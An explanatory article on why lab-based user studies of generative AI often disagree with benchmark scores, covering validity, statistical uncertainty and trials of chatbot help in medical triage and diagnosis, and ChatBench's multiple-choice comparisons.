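# Why user studies of generative AI can disagree with benchmark scores

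## What a benchmark measures and what a user study measures

Generative AI systems, such as chatbots and image generators, produce text, pictures or other material on request. Two of the main ways to evaluate them are benchmarks and lab-based user studies. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or prompts with a fixed rule for scoring what a model produces. In a lab-based user study, recruited participants use a system on set tasks under controlled conditions, in a room or online, while researchers record what the participants achieve, do and think.

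Benchmarks and user studies often give different results for the same system. A model can answer exam questions almost perfectly while people who use it on the same questions do much worse. A model that scores far below the leader on a benchmark can also be nearly as useful to its users. Benchmarks are cheaper and easier to repeat than user studies. In its 2026 notice *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends them to organisations short of time, expertise or money, but acknowledges that they cannot serve every purpose of an evaluation.

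### How a benchmark score comes about

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and divided each into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, so an answer counts as correct only if it equals the reference answer.

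To run a benchmark, an evaluator puts each item (a single question or problem) into a prompt, the text that the model receives, sometimes with instructions or a few solved examples. A program compares the model's reply with an answer key and records 1 for right or 0 for wrong. The evaluator often runs each item several times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, and then averages the scores.

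The answer format a benchmark requires can change a model's score, even when the questions and answer key stay the same. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the same models in more than one format on questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. In the letter-only format, the model had to reply with a single letter from A to D. In the free-text format, it received the question and the options without further instructions, and another model then identified the option chosen in the reply. Only the free-text format resembles what a person using a chatbot would see.

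Many tasks have no single right answer, so evaluators use an automatic judge, a program or model that scores outputs in place of a human rater. They usually give it a rubric, which lists the scoring levels and the criteria for each. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), public bodies from nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to check such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. They also warn that evaluators who decide to automate scoring tend to drift toward qualities that a machine can score easily. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 81% used exact match, 17% used a language model as judge and 13% used human ratings. Their sample ends in 2024, so the share using model judges has probably grown.

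No user takes part in these benchmarks. The model gets the whole problem, clearly worded, and usually has only one turn to respond. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports that single-turn tests still dominate existing benchmarks and conceal behaviour that builds up over a longer conversation.

### How a user study works

To recruit participants for a user study, researchers may pay people through an online panel, invite students, or look for professionals in the relevant field. Professionals are expensive to recruit, and researchers often compromise. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts who had run or were running studies of how access to a language model changes people's performance. One of them wanted to study how lawyers perform with AI but recruited law students because lawyers' time cost too much.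 The 16 studies discussed in the interviews had between fewer than 20 and nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110.

The study then randomly assigns each participant either to work with the AI system or to join a control group that works without it. Each group is called an arm. Because assignment is random, the arms differ in skill or motivation only by chance, so a difference in their results that is too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the system had an effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes randomized trials, which measure how access to a model changes what people do, from benchmarks, which assess the model's outputs.

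That comparison depends on what the control group may use. Some studies allow ordinary web search, and others allow rival software or human experts. The same chatbot will look more helpful next to no tools at all than next to a search engine. Control participants may also cheat by using AI. One expert told Paskov and colleagues to expect more of this than in a drug trial, where people in the control group can rarely get hold of the drug. Researchers also can't easily hide who has the AI, since participants are talking to it. Participants' hopes and suspicions about AI therefore become part of the measured effect.

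A between-subjects design compares people who work with the system to different people who work without it. In a within-subjects design, each person does both, which removes much of the noise from differences between people, but the first attempt may affect the second. Chang and colleagues therefore used both designs. Some of their participants tried each question alone before taking it to a chatbot, and others went straight to the chatbot, as the researchers supposed most people do in ordinary life.

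User studies record three kinds of outcome. Task success is whether the participant got the right answer or finished the job. Behaviour is what the participant did along the way, including the messages typed, the time taken, and the suggestions accepted or ignored. Stated opinion is what the participant reports afterwards in interviews or on rating scales such as usability questionnaires. *Evaluating Generative AI in the Lab* (Park, Dillmann and colleagues, 2026) names completion time, error rates and satisfaction as the traditional measures, and these suit systems that behave the same way each time. A participant can be quick and satisfied but still get the wrong answer, so a study that reports only one kind of outcome does not establish the others.

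### Three scores for one task

Most comparisons between the two methods rely on three scores. The model-alone score is how well the model does when it receives the whole task with no user involved. The assisted score is how well people do the task with the model, and the unaided score is how well they do it without the model.

In an invented task, participants must use two pages of fare rules to work out the refund for a traveller who cancelled a rail trip after using the outward half of the ticket. When researchers paste the rules and the full details of the trip into the prompt, the model gives the right amount 90% of the time. Of 100 people who work without the model, 50 get it right.

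Another 100 people work with the model. Sixty of them type in every relevant fact, and the model gives 54 of those the right amount. The other 40 forget to mention that the traveller had already used half the ticket, and the model gives all of them a wrong amount. So 54 people have a right answer on the screen and 46 have a wrong one. Four of the 54 distrust the answer and submit a wrong figure of their own. Ten of the 46 notice a problem, go back to the rules and correct the amount. The assisted score is 54 − 4 + 10, or 60%.

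| Score | Result | What produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Model-alone | 90% | The model, given every fact |
| Assisted | 60% | The model, plus what people told it and what they did with the reply |
| Unaided | 50% | People and the fare rules |

A benchmark report on this model would give 90%. A user study might give the assisted users' score, 60%, or their gain over the control group, 10 points. All three figures are correct, but comparing the 90 with the 10 means comparing an accuracy with a difference between two accuracies. If people caught more of the model's mistakes, the assisted score could rise above both the model's score and the unaided score. With a worse model and more trusting users, it could fall below the unaided score, which would mean the tool was doing harm.

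Few studies collect all three scores on the same items. Chang and colleagues did so for 396 MMLU questions. They built on an exploratory study by Lee and colleagues (2023), in which participants worked through 30 MMLU questions with a language model.

### People who grade, vote or use

Many evaluations that involve people are not user studies. Human raters often take the place of an answer key by reading and grading finished outputs. They did not write the prompt and do not have the problem the output is meant to solve. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes such judges as observers outside the exchange and proposes measuring what a person and a model can accomplish together.

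A preference vote is a person's choice of the better of two outputs or conversations. Chatbot Arena, a public website, collects votes from visitors who enter any prompt they like and compare two models' replies. Letting visitors choose the prompts is an advantage over using a fixed list, but nobody gives them a task or checks whether the winning reply is correct. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) criticises such votes as brittle or out of line with how people use AI.

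A field trial follows people in their own work or study, sometimes for months. The setting is realistic, but researchers have less control over it. Colleagues in different arms of the trial share tips, and the provider may update the model partway through without notice.

| Method | Who writes the prompts | What people do | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Test makers | Nothing during the test | Model-alone score |
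| Human rating | Usually test makers | Grade finished outputs | Average grade |
| Preference vote | The voter | Choose the better of two | Ranking of models |
| Lab-based user study | Participants | Carry out a set task | Assisted and unaided scores, behaviour, opinions |
| Field trial | Participants | Their own work | Change in real output |

A pilot by NIST (2025) shows how much prompt source and choice of judge can matter. The agency tested the same applications with fixed prompts and with human testers. For a meal-planning application, the fixed prompts were eight messages about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July, with changing conditions such as a nut allergy. The human testers planned a meal around their own diets or preferences and sent as many messages as they wanted. NIST calls this field testing, although the set tasks make it a lab-based user study by the definition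 above. Trained annotators labelled the conversations from both kinds of test, and the testers filled in questionnaires on topics such as accuracy and trust. NIST combined the answers into a risk score from 0 to 10, where higher is worse.

The meal planner scored 6.30 with the fixed prompts and 2.80 with the human testers. An application for discussing television series without spoilers scored 2.29 and 4.29, respectively. One of the fixed meal prompts asked for the food as raw as possible, which few ordinary users would do, and prompts like that may explain part of the meal planner's gap. Annotators and testers also disagreed about the testers' sessions. The meal planner scored 3.56 by the annotators' labels and 2.03 by the testers' own answers, while the television application scored 3.58 and 5.00. NIST lists the treatment of measurement uncertainty as unfinished work, so the sizes of these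 differences deserve little weight. Still, they run in opposite directions for the two applications, which is a reason not to expect fixed prompts to always err on the same side.

### Construct validity and ecological validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is said to measure. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam taken without calculators, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on this exam would be a poor guide to how it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle, so presenting the score as a measure of general mathematical ability would be overreaching. Only about half of the benchmark papers they reviewed offered any evidence of construct validity.

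User studies have a similar weakness. If a chatbot writes fluent prose and the graders reward fluency, participants' scores go up even though they understand the subject no better. Kelly and colleagues warn that such a study cannot support a claim that human capability has improved. The rail-refund task has a version of this problem, because "can work out a refund" might mean that the model can apply the rules or that a traveller using the model gets the right sum, and each meaning needs a different test.

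Ecological validity is the degree to which a study's conditions resemble ordinary use. Benchmarks tend to be weak on this measure, and fewer than a tenth of those in the review by Bean and colleagues used complete real-world tasks. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations* (2025), Wang, Ho and Koyejo found that even the way a question reaches the model can matter. They recruited 400 users of ChatGPT and 400 of Google's Gemini, who pasted prepared prompts into their own accounts, where the chatbot could draw on stored memories or past searches. The researchers also sent the prompts directly to the same models with no history attached. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without a history, compared with 35% in the users' accounts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to personalization, but a consumer app may also add hidden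 instructions that direct access lacks, so personalization may not be the whole cause. Either cause would make it harder to predict what users will see from tests that send prompts directly to the model.

A user study can lack ecological validity even though its participants are human. They work for a fee on a problem that somebody else chose, and may not care about the answer. Chang and colleagues paid participants a flat five dollars plus ten cents for each correct answer, hoping they would behave more like people who wanted to know. More realistic studies often give researchers less control, so researchers still run short and rather artificial ones.

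### How much of a disagreement is chance

Both methods draw samples, and samples vary. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could have written. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the score on the whole pool, is

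SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of items. A score of 80% on 1,000 items gives √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so it runs from roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

For a user study with 100 people in each arm and success rates near 50%, the standard error of each arm is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 points. The study's result is the difference between the arms, which has a standard error of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1 points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 14 points either way. The rail-refund study measured a gain of 10 points, from 50% to 60%, with an interval from about −4 to 24. The data are therefore consistent with both no benefit and a large one. Matching the benchmark's margin of 2.5 points would require about 3,100 people per arm. A study of the median size that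 Paskov and colleagues found, 110 people in two equal arms, would have a margin of almost 19 points.

The margin of error also depends on the study's design. Miller's formula for paired comparisons applies to people as well as to questions. If the same 100 people worked both with and without the model, and their results in the two conditions had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would shrink from 14 points to about 10. But if 100 people answer nine questions each, the margin is wider than it would be for 900 independent observations, because a strong participant tends to do well on all nine. Miller found the same effect in a reading benchmark with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent.

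The formula is an approximation, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against it for fewer than a few hundred data points. With 100 people per arm, the approximation is tolerable for success rates near 50% and gets worse as they approach 0 or 100%. NIST's *New Report* (2026) separates accuracy on the benchmark's own items from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The 1.3 points are the uncertainty for the wider population. The uncertainty for the 1,000 items themselves is smaller, because it comes only from the model's variation between attempts.

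Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Suppose one model beats another by four points on a benchmark, and a study with 100 users of each model finds no difference between them. The study could easily have missed an advantage of four points, or even ten, so the two results are compatible. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between the model-alone score of 90% and the assisted score of 60% in the rail-refund example, because an assisted score of 60% from 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 points.

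## Medical advice: accurate models, inaccurate users

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) found a wider gap than the one in the invented rail-refund task. They gave people in the UK short descriptions of an illness and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Three language models that received the same descriptions directly named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People who used those models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than people who worked without them.

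### The scenarios and the four groups

Three doctors drafted ten scenarios in everyday language and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. The options were self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, the emergency department and an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is bleeding around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each patient might have. Any condition on their combined list counted as relevant.

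Each scenario addressed the reader as the patient and described symptoms, lifestyle and medical history. The doctors included more detail than the case required, so participants had to work out which facts mattered, as they would if they were ill.

Between August and October 2024, the team used an online panel to recruit a sample of 1,298 adults that reflected the UK population, and randomly assigned them to four arms. People in three arms used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the web before it replies. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most chose a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each person handled at most two scenarios, and the team collected 600 responses per arm.

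Participants chose one of the five courses of action and then named, in their own words, all the conditions they considered relevant to that choice. A program marked the second answer right if at least one condition matched the doctors' list, allowing for some spelling errors, and did not deduct for wrong conditions. To get the model-alone scores, the researchers gave each model every scenario, with the same questions, 60 times.

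The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition (right answers per wrong answer) were 1.76 times those of the assisted groups, with a 95% interval of 1.45 to 2.13. The assisted groups named one in less than 34.5% of cases, so the control group did so in at most about 48%. Control participants were also more likely to name the serious "red flag" conditions. The assisted groups chose the right course of action in less than 44.2% of cases and did not differ significantly from the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

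On their project page, Bean and colleagues conclude that "people are better off using online searches or their own judgment", but this goes beyond the data. The control group could use both, so the trial can't separate their effects, and its members were no better than the participants using AI models at deciding where to go for help.

The marking rule also explains some of the 60-point gap between models and users. Any match earned full credit, so a longer list was more likely to score, and participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The course of action is a fairer comparison because models and users each had to pick exactly one. The models alone averaged 56.3% on this task, at least about 12 points more than their users. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o and Command R+ but not for Llama 3.

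### Where the right answers went

To find out what users had seen, Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the medical conditions mentioned in each conversation. A relevant condition appeared much less often in these conversations than when the models were given the whole scenario.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation | Right course of action, model alone |
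|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

There were two drops, the first from about 95% to about 69% and the second from there to less than 34.5%. Because these are three separate percentages, they do not establish that users accepted half of the good suggestions. Someone may recognise gallstones because a relative had them, whether or not the chatbot mentioned them. People who got a good suggestion may also have had an easier scenario, or described it better, than people who did not.

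If a relevant condition came up in 65.7% of the GPT-4o conversations and at most 34.5% of final answers contained one, then in at least 31% of the conversations the participant could see a relevant condition but left it out of the final answer. The same subtraction gives a minimum of 39% for Command R+. The true figures are higher if some participants got the right answer from their own knowledge.

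To find the causes of the first drop, the researchers read 30 randomly selected transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Several users mainly asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to raise anything else.

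The models also made mistakes. Twice a model began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more detail. In another conversation, the model gave too much weight to the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Thirty transcripts are too few to say how much of the drop came from users and how much from models. Even the share of incomplete first messages, 53%, has a margin of error of about 18 points.

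The second drop has more to do with how users interpreted the replies. The models' replies included an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, only 34.0% of which were relevant. Of the conditions participants listed in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant. Picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad. When asked to justify their choices, two users in the 30 transcripts cited the chatbot's manner, one of whom said it "seemed pretty confident".

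The model-alone score does not reflect this problem, because a reply gets full marks even if it lists one relevant condition among several irrelevant ones. A patient who reads that reply still has to work out which condition is relevant. The 94.9% score may be a fair measure of the model's medical knowledge, but it has poor construct validity as a measure of whether the model can advise a patient.

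*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) offers an explanation for the first drop, which is that language models learn to continue the text in front of them but not to notice what is missing from it. A doctor who hears about a headache, by contrast, asks how suddenly it began. The transcripts are consistent with this explanation but are not a test of it, and in some of them the model did ask for more information.

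### Exam questions on the same illnesses

Medical benchmarks mostly use questions from licensing exams. To test whether such questions would have predicted the users' results, Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 questions about the relevant conditions from MedQA, a widely used collection of exam questions. They then compared the models' accuracy on these questions with users' accuracy for each of the 30 pairs of model and scenario.

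In all 30 pairs, the model's exam accuracy was higher than the rate at which users named a relevant condition. In 26, it was also higher than users' accuracy on the course of action. The models usually scored above the 60% that a human candidate needs to pass. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions about an illness while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. The exam scores gave almost no indication of which scenarios users would find hard.

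That last finding is weaker than it looks because some conditions had few matching questions. Pneumonia had 40, but subarachnoid haemorrhage had 10 and tinnitus had six. A score of 80% on ten questions has a standard error of nearly 13 points, which can hide a moderate correlation. The gap between the models' exam scores and the participants' scores is much harder to dismiss, although the exam supplied answer options and the scenarios gave none for the diagnosis. The models' own scores on the scenarios are therefore a better comparison for the participants' scores. The team also ran the trial with simulated patients, who did better than the real participants.

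### Newer models

All three models date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to get higher benchmark scores but leave open whether users would benefit. Medical trials often test old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) examined 11,628 publications and found that the median randomized trial evaluated a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. The lag is due more to the use of discontinued model families than to slow research. Of the randomized trials that named a model, 62% used a family that its developer had discontinued. Among studies of families still in development, trials lagged no further behind than other designs, although only 22 trials were in that group.

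A much larger trial has used somewhat newer models. Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* enrolled 6,360 adults, each of whom read one of 48 short cases. They answered once without help, consulted either a search engine or one of two DeepSeek models, v3 or r1, and then answered again. The researchers also tested DeepSeek alone and 33 physicians on the same cases, so the trial should yield model-alone, assisted and unaided scores. The registry lists the trial as completed but contains no results. The researchers exclude anyone who finished in under 180 seconds with the search engine or under 360 seconds with the chatbot. Chatting takes longer, but the stricter cut-off may also remove more of the careless participants from the chatbot group, which could skew the comparison.

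Tests without human users suggest that the first drop has not gone away by itself. In July 2026, *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three current models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with four scripted patients. The patients opened with vague messages and revealed the danger later. One blamed vomiting on food poisoning but was a diabetic who had skipped an insulin injection. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply offered self-care advice before the patient had answered any question. None of the three models began the vomiting case by asking about chronic illness or regular medicines.

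A short instruction to ask questions before giving advice cut the 9 to zero. Even then, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about chronic illness or medicines in its first reply. All three did respond to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, and without the instruction they corrected a patient's unsafe plan in eight of nine cases. With four scripts and one run per combination, these counts show that the behaviour exists in 2026 models but don't establish how common it is. Hua and colleagues also cite a test in which ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies.

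*Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began recruiting in July 2026, is testing a remedy on people. All 220 planned participants get a chatbot as well as their usual sources. One version is an ordinary GPT-4o chatbot. The other asks about the patient's history before it suggests anything, then lists the possible conditions, the likelihood of each and a recommended course of action. The questions address the first drop and the layout addresses the second. Results are due in 2027, but even a clear result will concern an old model because the trial uses GPT-4o.

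### Acted illness and a control group with web access

Participants in the Oxford trial were pretending to be ill. They felt no pain and had no reason to fear the outcome. If a chatbot asked whether the pain got worse when they lay down, they could answer only from the written scenario. A real patient could check, and would probably try harder, but might also be too frightened or unwell to read a long reply. These differences could bias the result in either direction.

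Studies with real patients have so far examined different questions. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), physicians who watched every conversation never had to stop one for any of the safety reasons set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. In *Co-designed, patient-facing large language models for primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Basu discusses a randomized trial by Tao and colleagues of a chatbot that helps patients move from primary care to a specialist. In both settings the patient is already in contact with a clinic, whereas the Oxford participants had to decide whether to contact one.

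Because the control group had web access, the trial compares chatbots with what people already use rather than with no help. That is the more useful comparison in practice, since few people in the UK would otherwise have no source of advice. Such control groups are getting harder to keep free of AI because search engines now show AI-written summaries, which the Lahore researchers will block with a browser extension.

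### Medical students who gained from a model

A German trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, produced nearly the opposite result with a version of GPT-4o. It randomly assigned 68 medical students to diagnose three written cases of joint and immune disease with or without ChatGPT. Both groups could search the web. The students with ChatGPT put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, against 32.4% for the control group. ChatGPT's first suggestion was correct in 71.6% of cases.

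The researchers gave the students a prepared prompt and told them to enter the complete case, so the students did not have to decide what to tell the model. Anyone who left something out had to do it again. The prompt asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. This setup left little opportunity for the first drop and gave students some help with the second.

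The 34 students with ChatGPT gave 102 answers. The model was right in 73 of these cases, but the students gave a wrong diagnosis in 8 of them. They finished with 79 right answers, so the published figures imply that they found the correct diagnosis 14 times when the model's first suggestion was wrong (73 − 8 + 14 = 79). With 8 losses and 14 gains, chance could easily explain the students' lead over the model, but not their lead over the control group.

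Most of the model's errors came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. Before using ChatGPT, 73.5% of the students diagnosed her correctly. The model usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood, and the share of students who were right fell to 52.9%. Two students asked the model about the age limit for the juvenile disease and kept their correct answer. The students gained most on granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels that the model diagnosed reliably. Nobody in the control group found that diagnosis, while 85.3% of the ChatGPT users did.

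The trial probably overstates the benefit somewhat. Students in the ChatGPT group answered every case twice, first without the model, and spent 505 seconds on a case compared with 287 in the control group. They may also have been stronger to begin with, since the control group got only 55.9% on the rheumatoid arthritis case. When Roemer and colleagues compared the same students before and after using the model, the odds of a correct diagnosis rose by a factor of 4.4, which is still a large effect but smaller than the factor of 7.0 they found between the groups. After students used ChatGPT, however, their confidence in a diagnosis no longer predicted whether it was correct.

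### Physicians and the same cases

Physicians should benefit even more from a model if expertise is all that's needed. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six difficult, unpublished cases from real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. The researchers scored each answer on possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

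The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 points with an interval from −4 to 8. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but in only three runs over the six cases. Its 16-point lead over the control group has an interval from 2 to 30. A researcher had also refined the prompt over several attempts, so GPT-4's score partly reflects that person's prompting skill, which the physicians may have lacked.

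Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists other proposed explanations, such as physicians clinging to their first impression and dismissing correct suggestions that contradicted it, but notes that the trial tested none of them. Chat logs give the prompting explanation little support. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) reports a later analysis that compared physicians who entered the entire case with those who copied parts, wrote summaries or typed short searches, and none of these approaches was associated with higher scores.

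Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases and scoring scheme but changed how physicians worked with the model. Their 70 physicians pasted the whole case into a customised GPT-4. One group saw the model's analysis first. The other group answered first, pasted in their answer as well, and received a comparison of where they and the model agreed and disagreed. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, compared with 75% for physicians' answers before they consulted the model. The model alone scored 87% according to the paper's results section and 90% according to its abstract, and neither group scored significantly lower.

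Physicians can get more out of GPT-4 on these cases than they did in the earlier trial, but it is unclear which change was responsible. Everett and colleagues changed the input, the model's instructions and the order of work all at once, and their study took place a year later. They also had no separate control group. The 75% is the same physicians' score before they revised their answers, and some people improve on a second look without any help. The physician's and the model's opinions may not have been independent either, since the transcripts suggested that the physician's answer influenced the model's analysis, which was supposed to be separate.

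The results also depended on the task. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 92 physicians answered questions about what to do next, such as whether to order a biopsy for a lump found by chance in a patient who might not return for follow-up. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0%, and those without it scored 35.7%. The adjusted difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%. These percentages look low because the marking scheme gave credit for every answer that a panel of experts thought reasonable, and no one was expected to give them all.

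Physicians with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case. Goh and colleagues think the model may have made them pause and consider the patient's circumstances. They also acknowledge that physicians may have scored higher because they wrote more, since models write at length and the scoring scheme did not penalise wrong answers.

### What expertise and the task change

| Trial | Users | Outcome | Model-alone | Assisted | Unaided |
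|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | Public | Relevant condition | 94.9% | Under 34.5% | Up to about 48% |
| Bean and colleagues | Public | Course of action | 56.3% | Under 44.2% | No clear difference from assisted |
| Roemer and colleagues | Students | Correct first diagnosis | 71.6% | 77.5% | 32.4% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | Physicians | Reasoning score | 92% | 76% | 74% |
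| Everett and colleagues | Physicians | Reasoning score | 87% or 90% | 82% to 85% | 75% |
| Goh and colleagues, management | Physicians | Management score | 43.7% | 43.0% | 35.7% |

The percentages measure different things, so they can only be compared within a row. Even so, more expertise did not consistently bring more benefit. Students gained 45 points over their control group, while fully trained and junior physicians in the first diagnostic trial gained almost nothing.

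Expertise probably matters in two ways. A physician knows to mention how quickly a headache came on, and can often tell a plausible suggestion from a poor one. But the professionals in these trials hardly needed the first skill, because another doctor had already put their case into clinical order. The Oxford participants also had a written case, but it was a lay account with irrelevant details mixed in. No trial here gave the same cases to the public and to physicians, so the effect of expertise can't be separated from the effect of the case material.

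In both the students' trial and Everett and colleagues' study, the whole case was entered into the chatbot, and the assisted score came close to the model's or passed it. Physicians in the management trial matched the model while writing their own prompts, so entering the whole case isn't always necessary. Given the chat-log analysis, it may not be sufficient either. A better test would give everyone the same chatbot and randomly assign them to paste in the case or describe it themselves.

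The studies also differ in how much a model could improve users' scores. Students in the control group, who were diagnosing unfamiliar diseases, scored 32.4%, far below the model, whereas physicians in the diagnostic trial scored 74% without a model. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions, whose symptoms many people know or can look up, and they expect that rarer illnesses might give different results. With those illnesses, a chatbot might have a larger advantage over a search engine, but users would also be less able to notice its mistakes. The students had this difficulty with a disease they had not considered until ChatGPT suggested it.

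## Exam questions answered by models and by people using them

In the Oxford trial, the models' exam questions covered the same illnesses as the participants' cases but were a different task. Chang and colleagues removed that difference in ChatBench by giving the same 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to models, to people, and to people using those models. The model-alone scores still poorly predicted the assisted scores. The two differed by an average of 21 percentage points when the model alone could reply only with a letter, and by 10 points when it could reply in free text, so about half of the original gap came from the answer format rather than from anything users did.

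### One set of questions for models and people

The questions covered elementary, high-school and college mathematics, conceptual physics and moral scenarios. In one, the task was to pick which of 458, 463, 547 and 559 does not give 500 when rounded to the nearest hundred. MMLU contains some faulty questions, so the researchers kept only questions that had passed a published manual review. They also checked by hand every question that OpenAI's o1 model got wrong.

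For the main study, they recruited 650 people in the US through an online panel and randomly assigned each to a subject, a model and a condition. The models were GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8b, a small, weaker model from Meta. Participants answered a few questions alone, then nine with an unnamed chatbot. They either tried each question themselves first (the answer-first condition) or could use the chatbot immediately (direct-to-AI). They had to send at least one message per question but could otherwise use the chatbot as they liked. The study and two pilots produced 7,336 conversations, but the main results come only from the 650 participants.

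Chang and colleagues prevented participants from copying and pasting the questions, both to imitate people who have a question only in their heads and to stop participants from taking the questions to another chatbot. The restriction probably widened the gap between the scores, because a student with a worksheet on the screen would paste the question. For that student, the free-text score is a fair estimate of how often the chatbot's first reply would be right.

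### How closely the scores agreed

Each model answered every question 50 times in each format, with the same settings as the participants' chatbot. The letter-only scores below come from the usual version of that test, which shows the model five solved examples before the question.

| Model and subject | Letter-only | Free-text | Assisted, direct-to-AI | Assisted, answer-first | Unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
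| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 74% | 99% | 92% | 90% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 49% | 85% | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 44% | 73% | 52% | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 96% | 97% | 84% | 84% | 55% |
| GPT-4o, moral scenarios | 80% | 72% | 79% | 78% | 73% |
| Llama, elementary maths | 43% | 88% | 86% | 90% | 81% |
| Llama, high-school maths | 30% | 64% | 62% | 64% | 45% |
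| Llama, college maths | 30% | 41% | 46% | 48% | 40% |
| Llama, physics | 57% | 62% | 67% | 73% | 46% |
| Llama, moral scenarios | 31% | 49% | 72% | 74% | 79% |

In mathematics, the letter-only scores were too low. GPT-4o got 49% of the high-school questions right when it answered with a single letter and 85% when it answered in free text, probably because it could work through the steps before choosing. In conceptual physics, which needs less calculation, its scores in the two formats were nearly the same. But calculation can't fully explain the difference, because Llama's score on moral scenarios also rose in free text, from 31% to 49%.

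The free-text scores overestimated users' results in some cases and underestimated them in others. GPT-4o alone scored 7 to 21 points higher than its users in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama alone scored about the same as its users in mathematics, but on moral scenarios it scored 49% while its users scored more than 70%. People without a chatbot scored 79% on moral scenarios, so Llama's users were probably relying on their own judgement.

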